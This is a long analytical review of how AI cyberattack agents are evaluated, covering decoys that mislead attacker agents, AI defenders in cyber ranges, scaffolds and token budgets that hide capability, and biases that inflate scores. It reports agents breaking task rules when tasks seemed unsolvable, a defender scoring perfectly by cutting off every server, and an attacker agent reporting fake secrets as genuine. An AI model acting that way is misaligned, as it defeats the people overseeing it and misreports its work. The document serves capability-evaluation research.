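ARTEX also drew false conclusions. In 30 of 110 valid runs with decoys, it reported a planted fake secret as genuine, although its instructions told it to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts. In 20 of those 30 runs, it had no working exploit. Opus 4.8 had similar instructions and never submitted a fake secret in 80 runs, so agents seem to differ greatly in how easily decoys fool them.

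The fall in real compromises is too large to be chance, but the test conditions favoured the defence. All the targets were single web applications, and the router never had to work out which requests came from the same attacker, a task that is harder on a busy public website. Roh and colleagues didn't test the simpler option of blocking a visitor at the first sign of an attack. Their results therefore show that the whole system protected the applications, but not that deceiving an agent works better than blocking it.

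*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested decoys separately from ordinary security fixes. The target was a small mock service that leaked a real access key. A very small language model, with 4 billion parameters, stole the protected records in all 20 attempts. When Ghifiardi removed the leak, the model failed in all 20. When he replaced the leaked key with a fake one, the model also failed in all 20, and the system identified and cut off the attacker in 19 of them.

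Fixing the leak had already stopped every attack, so adding the decoy could not prevent any more. But the decoy revealed that someone was attacking, which the fix alone could not do. In an earlier trial, a somewhat larger model ignored decoys placed beside the leak and went straight for the real key. In another, a legitimate AI agent that already had the correct key tried the fake one and lost its access. Companies that run their own agents may therefore be unable to rely on the usual assumption that only intruders touch decoys.

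Stronger attackers were harder to mislead with a decoy in one set of tests. In *AgentTrap*, Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) placed the decoy beside a real, vulnerable part of a web application and adapted the decoy's replies to the attacker's actions. Eight attack agents, each running on two models, made three attempts per model. With the decoy, successful attacks on the real target fell from 46 of 48 runs (95.8%) to 38 (79.2%). Five of the eight lost successes came from two agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Agents running on Claude models succeeded in 17 of 18 runs without the decoy and 16 of 18 with it.

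This effect is modest compared with the near-total protection in Roh and colleagues' tests, probably largely because the tests were designed differently. In *AgentTrap*, the real target stayed within reach throughout, so an agent that stopped pursuing the decoy could return to the real target. Roh and colleagues' router prevented agents from doing this.

Decoys can still work when the real target is reachable. *AgentSnare* (2026) gave four attacker models three attempts each at 15 web tasks, while adding fake files and services in response to their actions. According to Roh and colleagues, none exploited a real target. In an older test, *Perry* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet stole data in 2 of 10 attempts without decoys and in none of 30 with them. If the decoys had no effect, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The agent spent about 90% of its commands on decoys, which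 is clearer evidence that they distracted it.

Decoys may protect less once attackers expect them. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) reports that an agent given specific clues correctly identified decoy systems in 97% of cases, compared with 19% without the clues. But expecting deception can also hinder attackers, at least human ones. In an experiment with 130 professional security testers, described in *Rouxii* (2026), those told deception might be present made less progress, even when they couldn't reliably tell which systems were fake.

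The evidence on decoys is recent and mostly comes from small web applications, with one to three runs per task. It shows that decoys can mislead current agents, but it isn't enough to reliably estimate how much decoys would protect a company network.

### Adding an AI defender

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, from April 2026, tested active responses. In its main result, attackers captured 41 to 100% of the flags or hosts on undefended networks and 0 to 55% when AI agents defended them. These percentages don't measure how often an attack succeeded.

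Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker in every defended test. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model that Alias Robotics sells. The researchers used two simulated networks with a one-hour limit and two professional training exercises with no fixed limit, and they ran most conditions only once.

| Network | No defender | Defender on one host | Defender(s) covering the whole network |
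|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hosts | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 | 0 |
| 30 hosts | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 of 30 | 0 |
| Enterprise exercise, about 20 hosts | 11 of 13 discovered hosts | – | 6 (Opus 4.6) or 11 (alias2-mini) |
| Military exercise, about 15 hosts | 16 hosts, in about 48 hours | – | 0 |

The upper figure of 55% comes from the enterprise exercise, where the attacker took 6 hosts against the Opus defender and 11 with no defender. That figure leaves out the weaker defences. The attacker still captured 60 to 70% of the flags when a defender protected only one host, and defending with alias2-mini didn't reduce the number of enterprise hosts lost. Overall, good defenders with control of the whole network stopped or slowed the attacker, while poorly placed or less capable ones often made little difference.

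Even the reduction from 11 hosts to 6 may not have been due to the defender. In one of the enterprise exercise's two undefended sessions, where some workstations crashed, the attacker also took only six hosts. The defender probably did slow the attack, since the defended session lasted 12 hours, compared with about 4 for the best undefended one, but the attacker still gained control of the domain.

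In that run, the Opus defender changed the company's account passwords but left the default passwords on the security monitoring system. The attacker logged in to that system and found one of the new administrator passwords in its records.

### How the test design affected the result

Several choices helped the defenders. In the training exercises, they started 30 minutes before the attacker, with a full description of the network and administrator passwords for its machines. A company's security team knows its own network but rarely knows when an attack will begin. The attacker also set off thousands of alerts, even though it was instructed to be stealthy. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes the defenders look better than they are.

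Defenders got perfect scores on the 30-host network by blocking incoming traffic so broadly that every server became unreachable. This stopped the attacker, but it would also have shut out customers and employees. The score counted only the flags lost, so it didn't penalise that disruption.

Other choices helped the attacker. The networks contained old, well-known flaws and default passwords that a careful company would have removed. The defenders' instructions were written for Opus 4.6 and not adapted to alias2-mini, which locked itself out of its own machine four hours into the enterprise exercise.

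Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones. Newer models might get past the same defences, but newer defenders might also be better. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues expect the two to improve together, which would keep defended ranges useful as tests when undefended ones become too easy. This depends on both sides having similar models. In the enterprise exercise, the defender with the weaker model hardly slowed the attack.

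### Why the enterprise network fell and the military one held

Much of the same team ran a larger comparison on the two training exercises in *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026). They told Opus 4.6 to imitate five known hacking groups. Each imitation attacked each network twice, once against an Opus 4.6 defender and once against alias2-mini, for 20 experiments in total. The defenders again had a 30-minute head start, and the attackers had about five and a half hours.

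All ten attacks on the enterprise network compromised at least two hosts, and the largest compromised twelve. On the military network, nine of the ten attacks compromised no hosts, and the other compromised two after the defender's session had ended.

The researchers used slightly inconsistent labels in describing this as a clean split. They counted the loss of two hosts as a win for the attacker on the enterprise network but as a marginal success for the defender on the military one. Relabelling one run would not change the overall pattern, since the attackers took 72 hosts in the enterprise runs and 2 in the military runs.

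Balassone and colleagues attribute the difference to the networks' layouts. The enterprise network was flat, so an intruder who controlled one machine could easily reach others. The military network had two separate organisations, each divided into sections with controlled traffic between them, and the attackers rarely got beyond its outer machines.

Layout is a plausible explanation, but the networks also differed in login security. The enterprise network had preset passwords on its firewalls and security tools, while the military network, according to the earlier study, had strong passwords and limits on repeated login attempts. With only two networks, the experiments can't separate the effect of layout from that of passwords. Running the same attacks on the enterprise network with strong passwords, and on the military network with preset ones, would show which mattered more.

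Some evidence from the enterprise runs suggests that passwords mattered. The attackers took the fewest hosts, two and three, in runs where the defender had changed the main account passwords before the attack began. In eight of the ten runs, the attackers used preset passwords to take over the defender's tool for managing the company's machines.

The better defender also lost fewer hosts, though the researchers declared the same side the winner with either one. Opus 4.6 lost an average of 4.6 enterprise hosts, while alias2-mini lost 9.8 and did worse against all five imitated groups.

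Early detection helped surprisingly little in these experiments, and preparation seems to have mattered more. The fastest detection in the enterprise runs came after eight minutes, but that attacker went on to take twelve hosts. One defender on the military network never noticed the attacker and lost nothing.

The military result doesn't show that agents can't break into such networks. In the earlier study, Opus 4.6 eventually did so without a defender, over about 48 hours in total. Its first session lasted a little over four hours and gained only three hosts. Many of the later attacks might therefore have fallen well short of complete control in five and a half hours even without a defender. Balassone and colleagues reply that the attackers had run out of new approaches and were repeating scans long before time ran out. That makes a slightly longer session unlikely to help, but it doesn't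 rule out success after several fresh starts.

### Are agents getting better at avoiding detection?

In Irregular's short tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% at evasion, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, while its other scores rose. This could mean that evasion is lagging behind other skills.

The suite is small, however. It has 22 tasks in three areas, and Astra solved 20 of them at least once. Since it had perfect scores in the other two areas, both of the tasks it never solved must be evasion tasks. Irregular doesn't say how many evasion tasks there are, but the scores set a lower limit. If every task counts equally and two of *n* tasks have a success rate of zero, then:

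highest possible average = (*n* − 2) / *n*

An average of 52% therefore requires at least five evasion tasks. With exactly five, Astra would have succeeded in about 87% of its attempts at the three tasks it could solve, which would mean that it was good at most evasion tasks but completely stuck on two. With ten, it would have succeeded in about 65% of its attempts at the other eight, which would suggest a more general weakness.

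The averages could also be nearly equal because Astra improved at some tasks and became worse at others. A one-point difference on such a small test can't show that progress has stopped.

The lag is probably real, but its size is unknown. The attacker-defender experiments offer some independent support for it. Opus 4.6 was noisy even when instructed to be stealthy, and in 20 experiments Balassone and colleagues saw none of the usual techniques for hiding an attack, although several of the groups the model was imitating are known for them. However, both studies used closely related scaffolds and the same attacking model, which is older than the two models Irregular compared.

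Poor evasion also didn't stop Astra from roughly doubling Sol's average on CyScenarioBench, which has automated monitoring. Poor evasion mainly helps organisations that can act on an alert, and on the enterprise network most defenders noticed the attacker but still lost.

### Size and noise also burden defenders

Defenders also have more to watch on a large network. Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah (2026), in *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models*, measured this in a simulation with a scripted attacker. At each step the defender could isolate a host, place a decoy or do nothing. The researchers trained a separate defender for each of three network sizes, and also tested language models without special training.

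| Network | Trained defender: steps with a successful move to another host | Trained defender: steps in which the attacker disrupted its target | Llama-3.3-70B: steps with a successful move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 hosts | 5.3% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 100 hosts | 14.9% | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| 1,010 hosts | 18.0% | 15.2% | 1.0% |

The first measure, which the researchers call the compromise rate, is the share of steps that were successful moves, not the share of the network that the attacker controlled. Each episode had 100 steps, so 18.0% means about 18 successful moves. If each reached a new host, the attacker gained less than 2% of the largest network. By the same assumption, the 5.3% on the smallest network would be about a third of its 15 hosts. The rate on that network is also limited because the attacker has only 14 other hosts to take.

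The disruption rate is better evidence that the trained defender struggled with larger networks, because it measures the attacker's final goal. It rose from 1.2% to 15.2% as the networks grew. But Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available language model, kept disruption at or below 0.1% on all three networks, so the difficulty came at least partly from the trained defender and not from size itself.

A 70-billion-parameter language model specialised in security did less well, allowing the attacker to move in 1.3% of steps on the smallest network and 14.5% on the largest. All the results come from 20 episodes per condition against one scripted attacker, so they don't show how either kind of defender would do against an agent that adapts.

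Ordinary activity can mislead defenders as well. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, tested this on a network of 37 virtual machines, where simulated employees on some machines sent emails and opened files. The attacker and the defenders were automated programs without a language model. The defenders could shut down machines or cut them off from other parts of the network, but doing so disrupted work.

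The simulated employees roughly doubled the rate of false alerts, from 1.7% to 3.3% for each type of attack activity at each check. Against an attacker that went directly for one target, this increased the best automated defender's total losses by about 80% and more than doubled the losses of the other two. Most of the increase came from needless shutdowns. The other two defenders also lost more to the attack itself, perhaps because they were busy responding to false alerts.

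With employees present, the best automated defender had a total penalty of about 5,800 points against this direct attacker, compared with about 2,900 for doing nothing. Against an attacker that explored more widely, the best automated defender did better than doing nothing, with a penalty of about 8,600 points compared with about 10,900. Five people with experience reading security logs did the same job, three against the direct attacker and two against the exploring one. Their average penalty was about 2,900 to 3,000 points in both cases, mainly because they ignored most of the false alerts.

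Five people are too few for a precise comparison, but Nyberg and colleagues' scoring penalizes defenders for making servers unreachable, which *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* did not do. Under their rules, a defender that made every server unreachable would keep out the attacker and still get a very poor score.

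## When do tests make agents look weaker than they are?

Testers can accidentally make a capable agent fail by giving it awkward tools, a small budget or too few attempts. Evaluators call this under-elicitation, and the resulting scores understate the threat from any attacker who could easily provide better conditions.

### Incalmo and its versions

The clearest example comes from the Incalmo experiments. In the first version, which Anthropic described in 2025, six language models attacked ten simulated networks with 25 to 50 hosts. When the models typed their own commands, none completed an attack from start to finish, and together they stole only one file. When Incalmo carried out their plans, models took over five networks completely and four partly.

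Singer and colleagues then expanded their benchmark, MHBench, to 40 networks with 22 to 50 hosts. They designed 10 by hand and generated 30 with a program. Claude Sonnet 4 made five attempts of up to 75 minutes on each network with each setup. It succeeded at least once on 3 networks by typing commands and on 37 with Incalmo. With Incalmo, it succeeded in all five attempts on 28 networks, so counting the best of five doesn't explain the large difference.

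The researchers wrote the instructions for the weaker setup with an expert at a leading AI company, and that setup did better than the other language-model attack systems they tried. So even a careful tester in 2025 could easily have concluded that Sonnet 4 was almost incapable of attacking several hosts in a row.

With Incalmo, the model chooses actions but doesn't type the commands. The five kinds of action are scanning a network, moving to another host, raising privileges, searching a host for information and copying data out. Helper programs without a language model carry out each action by established methods. Other programs keep a database of what has been found, work out possible attack routes and maintain control of the compromised hosts.

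### Why typed commands failed

Singer and colleagues compared the records of failed attempts with their own solutions to find out what went wrong. Depending on the model and network, 47 to 90% of the agent's actions were irrelevant to the attack, such as trying to exploit services that had no flaw. The agent also used the wrong commands for 6 to 41% of its tasks. One such mistake could end the attack, because everything behind the host the agent failed to compromise stayed hidden.

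When an exploit did work, the agent often reused it for every later command instead of setting up a stable connection, and this reuse became less reliable with each additional host. The agent's working record also filled up with details. In one attempt, a single command returned more than 30,000 characters of file paths, which probably made it harder for the model to keep track of its plan.

The researchers then removed or replaced parts of Incalmo to see which ones mattered.

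| What the model had | Models | Networks with a success |
|---|---|---|
| Typed commands | Sonnet 4 | 3 of 40 |
| Full Incalmo | Sonnet 4 | 37 of 40 |
| Full Incalmo | Ten models | 6 to 9 of 10, depending on the model |
| High-level actions, but no direct access to the database and route finder | Several models | 1 to 5 fewer than with full Incalmo |
| 19 ready-made small actions, with the database and route finder | Ten models | 0 of 10 |
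| High-level actions, all carried out by Sonnet 3.5 | Sonnet 3.5 | 0 of 3 |

The most surprising result is that the models failed completely even with ready-made small actions. Those actions included working exploits, so the models no longer had to write any, and they could still look up possible routes. Lack of technical knowledge therefore can't be the whole explanation. The models also needed someone to combine the small actions into larger ones that worked reliably.

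Singer and colleagues conclude that this kind of abstraction mattered more than model size. Small models using Incalmo succeeded on 9 of the 10 networks in this comparison, while larger models typing commands succeeded on 2. On the network modelled on the Equifax theft, Sonnet 4 got only one file by typing commands, while the much smaller Haiku 3.5 stole all the data from every database using Incalmo.

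This comparison covers only models from 2024 and early 2025, and small and large models from the same period differ modestly. It doesn't show that tools will always matter more than models, especially since later models improved so much.

### Hidden ability or borrowed expertise?

Good evidence suggests that Incalmo's designers supplied most of the skill behind its success, though the models may instead have already known how to attack a network and only lacked a good way to act. The helper that moves between hosts searches a library for an exploit that fits the target, and the route finder can suggest where to go next. When Sonnet 3.5 had to do all the helpers' work itself, with up to ten interactions per task, it succeeded on none of the three networks tested. It could succeed on all three when it replaced only one helper, such as the one for moving between hosts.

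The language model does contribute something. The researchers also tried Caldera, an attack program with more than 1,000 ready-made actions and no language model, and it was largely ineffective. It tended to attack the machine it was running on. But Caldera also lacks Incalmo's route finder, so this comparison doesn't isolate the model's contribution. A better test would connect Incalmo's helpers to a simple script that always takes the next suggested route. If the script came close to 37 successes, the language model would account for little of Incalmo's performance. Ten quite different models all succeeded on at least six of ten networks, which suggests that the planning left to them was not very demanding.

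The remaining failures are better evidence of weaknesses in the models. The three networks where Sonnet 4 failed required a second scan from inside, and the model didn't seem to understand that a scan can give different results from different places. Models also sometimes took one asset and stopped, though they could have asked the route finder for more targets.

Where the skill comes from doesn't matter to an attacker who can get the tool, and Singer and colleagues published Incalmo's code. But expertise built into a tool doesn't transfer as easily to new targets. Anthropic said of the first version that the researchers had built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind, and that attackers would need new ones to threaten working networks. The 30 generated networks partly answer this objection because their layouts varied, but their flaws were still known ones that Incalmo's helpers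 could handle. The score of 37 out of 40 is therefore a reasonable estimate of what someone with a well-stocked toolkit could have done in 2025, but an overestimate of what the model could have done alone.

### Do newer models still need the helpers?

Anthropic later repeated part of the experiment with newer models. *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its announcement that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could succeed on "a minority of the networks" without the toolkit. Anthropic also published a comparison of two models' attempts on the Equifax network. Sonnet 3.5, typing commands, searched its own machine for passwords, concluded that the environment was too restricted and stopped without scanning the target. Sonnet 4.5 identified the vulnerable software, wrote a working exploit and copied data from at least two databases.

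Sonnet 4.5 did this in only two of five attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate from 5 to 85%. Without the toolkit, it made no meaningful progress on five of the nine networks tested. It also took far less data than Sonnet 3.5, which had used the toolkit to copy data from all 48 databases. The flaw dates from 2017 and many people have written about it, so Sonnet 4.5 probably also relied on memory.

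By April 2026, models no longer needed helpers of this kind for some long attacks. Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones with ordinary attack tools and a scaffold that summarised its older history. The summaries kept that history from growing too long, which had been a problem for earlier agents, and the model planned the attack and wrote the commands itself. Running the 2026 models on MHBench with typed commands would show how much of the old gap remains.

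Tools still make some difference. GPT-5.5 took control of Chrome's V8 engine only when it used OpenAI's own coding tool. But attackers have less work to do now that good general tools come ready-made. RAND notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can write and run attack scripts on demand. The choice of tools also matters for safety decisions. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* lists the Incalmo networks among the tests for the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which links safety measures to what a model can do.

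### Larger token budgets

Until late 2025, giving an agent more tokens rarely changed its score, because most models soon got stuck. AISI and Irregular then found that models released from November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budget. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

AISI found that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points:

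success rate at budget *T* ≈ success rate at budget *T*₀ + *b* × log₂(*T* / *T*₀)

Here *b* is the gain per doubling of the token budget. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might score 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so *b* is about 5.4 percentage points. Reaching 60% at the same pace would take another 5.6 doublings, or a budget of about 2.4 billion tokens. Larger budgets therefore keep helping, but each further gain of the same size takes far more tokens than the last. The formula must eventually fail, because no success rate can exceed 100%.

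The token budgets tested so far cost little. An attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. Few serious criminals would stop at 2 million tokens to save so little money.

The point at which the gains end is less clear. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports that all ten models tested on 71 security puzzles were still improving at 50 million tokens, and that three of five models were still improving on The Last Ones at 100 million. But the paper sets a low bar for "still improving": over the last doubling of the budget, a model's score must rise at a rate of at least one percentage point per tenfold increase. Two more successes in the 355 puzzle attempts (five per puzzle) would be enough, as would one more step in one of five attempts at The Last Ones. The tasks that agents solved only at high budgets are stronger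 evidence that low caps hide ability.

Low token caps understate agents' abilities most on long tasks. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed with the time a skilled person would take for each of 78 security puzzles and 211 software tasks. A task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first, while short tasks still get a full attempt. RangeBench's one-hour limit may have had a similar effect on its larger networks.

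*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* found that newer models solve security puzzles with fewer tokens, so a fixed token cap limits them less on old tasks. The cap becomes a problem again when testers move on to harder tasks.

### How a cap can change a forecast

In AISI's July 2026 analysis, the best models had an 80% time horizon of about 2 hours when capped at 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours when capped at 50 million. AISI had earlier found that the horizon was doubling every 4.7 months under the lower cap. For models released over the past year, it found a trend about 60% steeper under the higher cap.

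Suppose a forecaster wants to know when agents will reliably complete a 40-hour task, about one working week for a person. If a 60% steeper trend means that the doubling time falls from 4.7 months to 4.7 / 1.6, or about 2.9 months, the two caps give very different answers:

| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon now | 2 hours | 14 hours |
| Doublings needed to reach 40 hours | 4.3 | 1.5 |
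| Time per doubling | 4.7 months | 2.9 months |
| Wait | About 20 months | About 4.5 months |

Both columns use the same models and tasks, and most of the difference between them comes from the starting point. Even if the horizon doubled every 4.7 months under both caps, the wait under the higher cap would be only about 7 months.

These figures are only illustrative. The 4.7-month estimate covers models since late 2024, while the 60% comparison covers a shorter period. The 14-hour horizon is also longer than any task in AISI's set of puzzles, so it depends on the shape of the fitted curve. The forecast could easily be wrong by months under either cap, but ignoring the cap could make it wrong by more than a year.

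AISI still uses the lower cap so that results remain comparable over time, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. Results under that cap also show what an attacker could do with a small, fixed amount of computing. METR (2026) suggests that a single score is enough when more spending hardly changes it, and that testers otherwise need a measure that takes spending into account. Agents' scores in long cyberattacks clearly do change with spending, so reporting them at several budgets is much more useful than reporting them at one.

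### One long attempt or many short ones?

A tester with a fixed total budget can give the agent one long attempt or several short ones, and a poor choice can also hide ability. The model in AISI's illustration, which scores 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, could instead use the 50 million tokens for 25 attempts of 2 million each. If every short attempt at every task had an independent 5% chance of success, the model would solve about 72% of the tasks. But if it always solved the same 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and never the rest, 25 short attempts would still solve only 5%. The average score for a single short attempt is 5% in both cases, so the tester can't use it to decide which choice is better.

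Research on other kinds of task gives mixed evidence on whether one long attempt works better than several shorter ones. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) studied agents on open-ended problems, such as making code for graphics processors run faster. Past a certain point, one long session improved no faster than a series of fresh attempts, and often more slowly. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* found that splitting the budget helped most with written questions and least with tasks in which the agent works on a computer and its earlier actions leave lasting changes. A network attack is much more like those computer tasks. For example, no model has finished The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens, so three separate attempts at 10 million would probably all fail.

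Irregular proposes choosing the budget by cost per success:

cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successes

The cost per successful attack is high when the token budget is too small for the agent to finish. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. This measure is a sensible guide to what a criminal with many possible victims would spend. It is less suitable for a spy agency that wants to get into one particular network, because the agency may accept a very poor return if the attack eventually works.

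### A score that went from 5% to 100%

Tests of much weaker models had the same problems. *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models could exploit memory-handling flaws in small programs. GPT-4 Turbo scored 5% on one set of tasks. It saw the program's code and had to reply with a single input that would exploit it, without running the program or writing down its reasoning first.

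Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, used a system called Naptime to give the same model a debugger, a way to run code and room to reason. They also let it try up to 20 times. Its score rose to 100%.

| GPT-4 Turbo | One attempt | Best of 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original method, as repeated by Glazunov and Brand | 2% | 20% |
| Naptime | 71% | 100% |

Better tools contributed more than extra attempts. Even the 20% overstates what extra attempts alone achieved, because it is all partial credit, and the model never fully solved a task by the original method.

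The number of attempts could also affect which model looked better. On a harder set of tasks with Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo beat Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro by 32% to 22% with one attempt. With 20 attempts, Gemini was slightly ahead, 58% to 55%. Gemini's lead may be chance, but GPT-4 Turbo's clear advantage had disappeared. But when Anthropic compared its models on 37 security puzzles with 1, 10 and 30 attempts, Sonnet 4.5 came first each time.

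The wording of the prompt also affected scores. Google's smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 26% on the easier tasks with Naptime and 20 attempts. Adding a sentence that told it to find and exploit a flaw raised its score to as much as 72%.

A corrected score can be much higher without being alarming. Bhatt and colleagues' original score was far too low, but they were probably right to conclude that the models of 2024 were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence. Glazunov and Brand showed that the models were much better at the test, but still considered the models' work on vulnerabilities "rather basic". The tasks were short, and each one was certain to contain a flaw.

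### Refusals and technical faults

A refusal to attack gets the same score as a failed attack. Suppose a model refuses in 30 of 100 runs and succeeds in 42 of the other 70. Its score is 42%, but it succeeded in 60% of the runs where it tried. If Singer and colleagues had entered zeros for the OpenAI models that the public interface blocked, those models would have looked incapable, even though the experiment had not measured their ability.

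Even with refusals left out, the 60% figure could be too high, because models may refuse the most obviously harmful tasks more often, and those could also be the hardest. Testing with safeguards off, as AISI did with Zero Energy, avoids this problem. The 42% figure is still relevant to criminals with ordinary accounts, but not to someone who has downloaded a model and trained the refusals away.

Testers can find many of these problems by reading the records of what agents did. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 records that found both refusals and tool faults. Testers can't tell these apart from a lack of skill by looking only at the final score. For example, the record of Sonnet 3.5 on the Equifax network shows that the model misunderstood its situation, which is a real weakness, while the dropped connections in the Alias Robotics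 tests were faults in the setup.

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) discusses letting a person step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test. For instance, someone could reconnect a dropped session so that the attack can continue. This requires judgement, since the helper might also remove an obstacle that a real attacker would face. These tests also involve few attempts, so they are better for showing that something is possible than for measuring how often it works.

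### Asking outsiders to do better

Testers can also check their own efforts by inviting other people to get better results from the same models. Palisade Research, a non-profit group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, did this in 2025 by opening two capture-the-flag contests to AI teams and offering $7,500 in prizes.

Palisade ran the first contest with the training company Hack The Box. It lasted 48 hours and had 20 challenges in cryptography and in working out how programs function, according to Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025). CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* reports that five of the eight AI teams solved 19 of the 20 challenges, and the best finished just outside the top 20 among 403 human teams. The second contest had about 8,000 teams, and the best AI entries reached the top 10%. Palisade estimated that agents could reliably solve challenges that took a typical human participant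 up to an hour.

Five of the eight teams reached the same score, which suggests that several different scaffolds were good enough for these puzzles. The last challenge was probably beyond the models of the time, or beyond anything the teams could build in two days. The other three teams did worse, and a forecaster who had seen only one of their results would have underestimated what agents could already do.

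Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that in a Hack The Box contest in November 2025, the AI teams were faster but the human teams solved more. Both of Palisade's contests used puzzles, which require little of the coordination that Sonnet 4 failed at on MHBench. A similar contest on networks with dozens of hosts would be a better check on current tests.

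## When do tests make agents look more dangerous than they are?

Tests can also make an agent look more capable than it is. A cyber range may include an attack route that a real network lacks, contain flaws described in the model's training data, or leave out the risk of getting caught. Researchers have measured a few of these biases, but the size of others is mostly guesswork.

### Planted paths

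Planting an attack path in a test network guarantees that a solution exists, which may not be true of a real network. An agent that guesses it is in a test also has a reason to keep trying after repeated failures.

Believing that a task can be solved may have only a small effect on how long current models persist. In Zero Energy, which had no planted path, half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs took more than 42 hours. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes other tests in which a faulty prompt led agents to believe that they couldn't solve the task within its rules. AISI thinks tasks that seem unsolvable within the rules push models towards breaking them, although some agents broke them even with the correct instructions. Thinking a task impossible therefore doesn't reliably make an agent give up.

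The guarantee of a solution could matter much more. In simplified form:

success rate across real networks = share of networks with a usable route × success rate where a route exists

An early version of Claude Opus 5 finished The Last Ones in 8 of 10 attempts. If one real network in ten had a comparable attack route, the model would succeed against about 8% of networks. None of the tests described here measures how many real networks have such a route.

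### Weak networks and many targets

The main reply to the claim that tests overstate the danger is that real networks often contain worse flaws than a test does. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of AI vulnerability research, cite evidence that a fix for software on company computers can take more than six months to reach 90% of the machines, so a company with 200 machines could still have the flaw on more than 20 of them after six months. They also point out that test scores on selected targets don't establish what a system can do to real software. A neglected company network may be easier to attack than the test, so the scores could also understate the danger.

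Attackers can also try many targets. At a success rate of 8% per company, an attacker who tried 100 companies would expect about eight successes. Even if only one network in a hundred had a usable route, the attacker would have about a 55% chance of at least one success. At AISI's price of about $85 per long run with Claude Opus 4.6, 100 attempts would cost around $8,500, although newer models may cost more.

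This calculation assumes that one failure doesn't affect the next attempt. But victims may report the attack, and the company that provides the model may close the attacker's account. Trying many targets also doesn't help a spy agency that wants one particular network. Its success depends heavily on whether that network has a usable route.

### Keeping only the ranges an agent has solved

RangeBench includes only ranges that an AI agent solved during construction. The researchers built 1,840 candidates and kept 1,148, or 62.4%. Kimi-K3 then completed 55.7% of the retained ranges when it had full information. If it had failed on every rejected range, its success rate across all the candidates would have been 34.8%.

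That worst case is too pessimistic as a measure of skill, because many of the rejected ranges probably had no working route. To estimate how many were solvable, *RangeFactory* had Kimi-K3 retry 150 of them with the same exploit instructions the first agent had received. Kimi-K3 solved 12, or 8%. At that rate, about 55 of the 692 rejected ranges were solvable. If Kimi-K3 had failed on all 55 without the instructions, its score would have fallen from 55.7% to about 53%.

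Keeping only solvable ranges therefore seems to have inflated the score by at most about three points, unless a stronger agent could solve many more of the rejected ranges. The bias would have been larger if the researchers had given the first agent only one try. In a sample of 200 candidates, the agent solved 89 on its first try and another 31 after a second agent diagnosed its failures. Without those retries, the researchers would have thrown out about a quarter of the ranges it could solve.

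The earlier decision to take RangeBench's flaws from public collections of ready-made vulnerable environments may matter more. Someone had already shown how to reproduce each of these flaws. Flaws that nobody has managed to reproduce are probably harder to exploit, and RangeBench contains none of them. But criminals also prefer flaws with known exploits, so RangeBench represents the flaws they use better than it represents software flaws in general.

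### Familiar flaws and puzzles

A model may score well on a test because it read about the flaw or puzzle during training. Estimates of this effect range from no clear difference to a doubling of the score.

*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) tested agents on 180 capture-the-flag puzzles from 2017 to 2023, many of which had published solutions, and on new puzzles from five live competitions in 2025. Agents running on three older models solved 14.4% of the old puzzles and 6.3% of the new ones, with up to three attempts at each puzzle. The competitions behind the two sets had broadly similar difficulty ratings, but these ratings are crude, so the new puzzles may have been harder. The three models ranked in the same order on both sets, which suggests that familiarity with the puzzles distorts absolute scores more than comparisons between models.

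Lee and colleagues also told agents not to use prior knowledge of the old puzzles, and successes fell from 49 to 35 in 360 cases. A drop that large would occur by chance about one time in ten if the cases were independent. The instruction may also have failed to stop models from using that knowledge, or made them avoid ordinary security knowledge too.

*Patch-to-PoC* (2026) found a much smaller effect when agents tried to trigger 100 published flaws in the Linux kernel. In the stronger of two setups, the agent triggered 58.6% of the flaws fixed before the model's training data ended and 52.4% of those fixed later. This difference could easily be chance, but with only 100 flaws, the results are also compatible with a true advantage of up to about 26 points for the older ones. The agent always had the developers' fix, so memory may have helped less than it would have without the fix.

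Some comparisons of older and newer flaws rest on even less data. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) included 16 combinations of agent, model and task involving flaws newer than the model's training data, but these covered only three flaws. Its researchers warn against pooling the results because a few unusually hard or easy flaws would determine the overall result.

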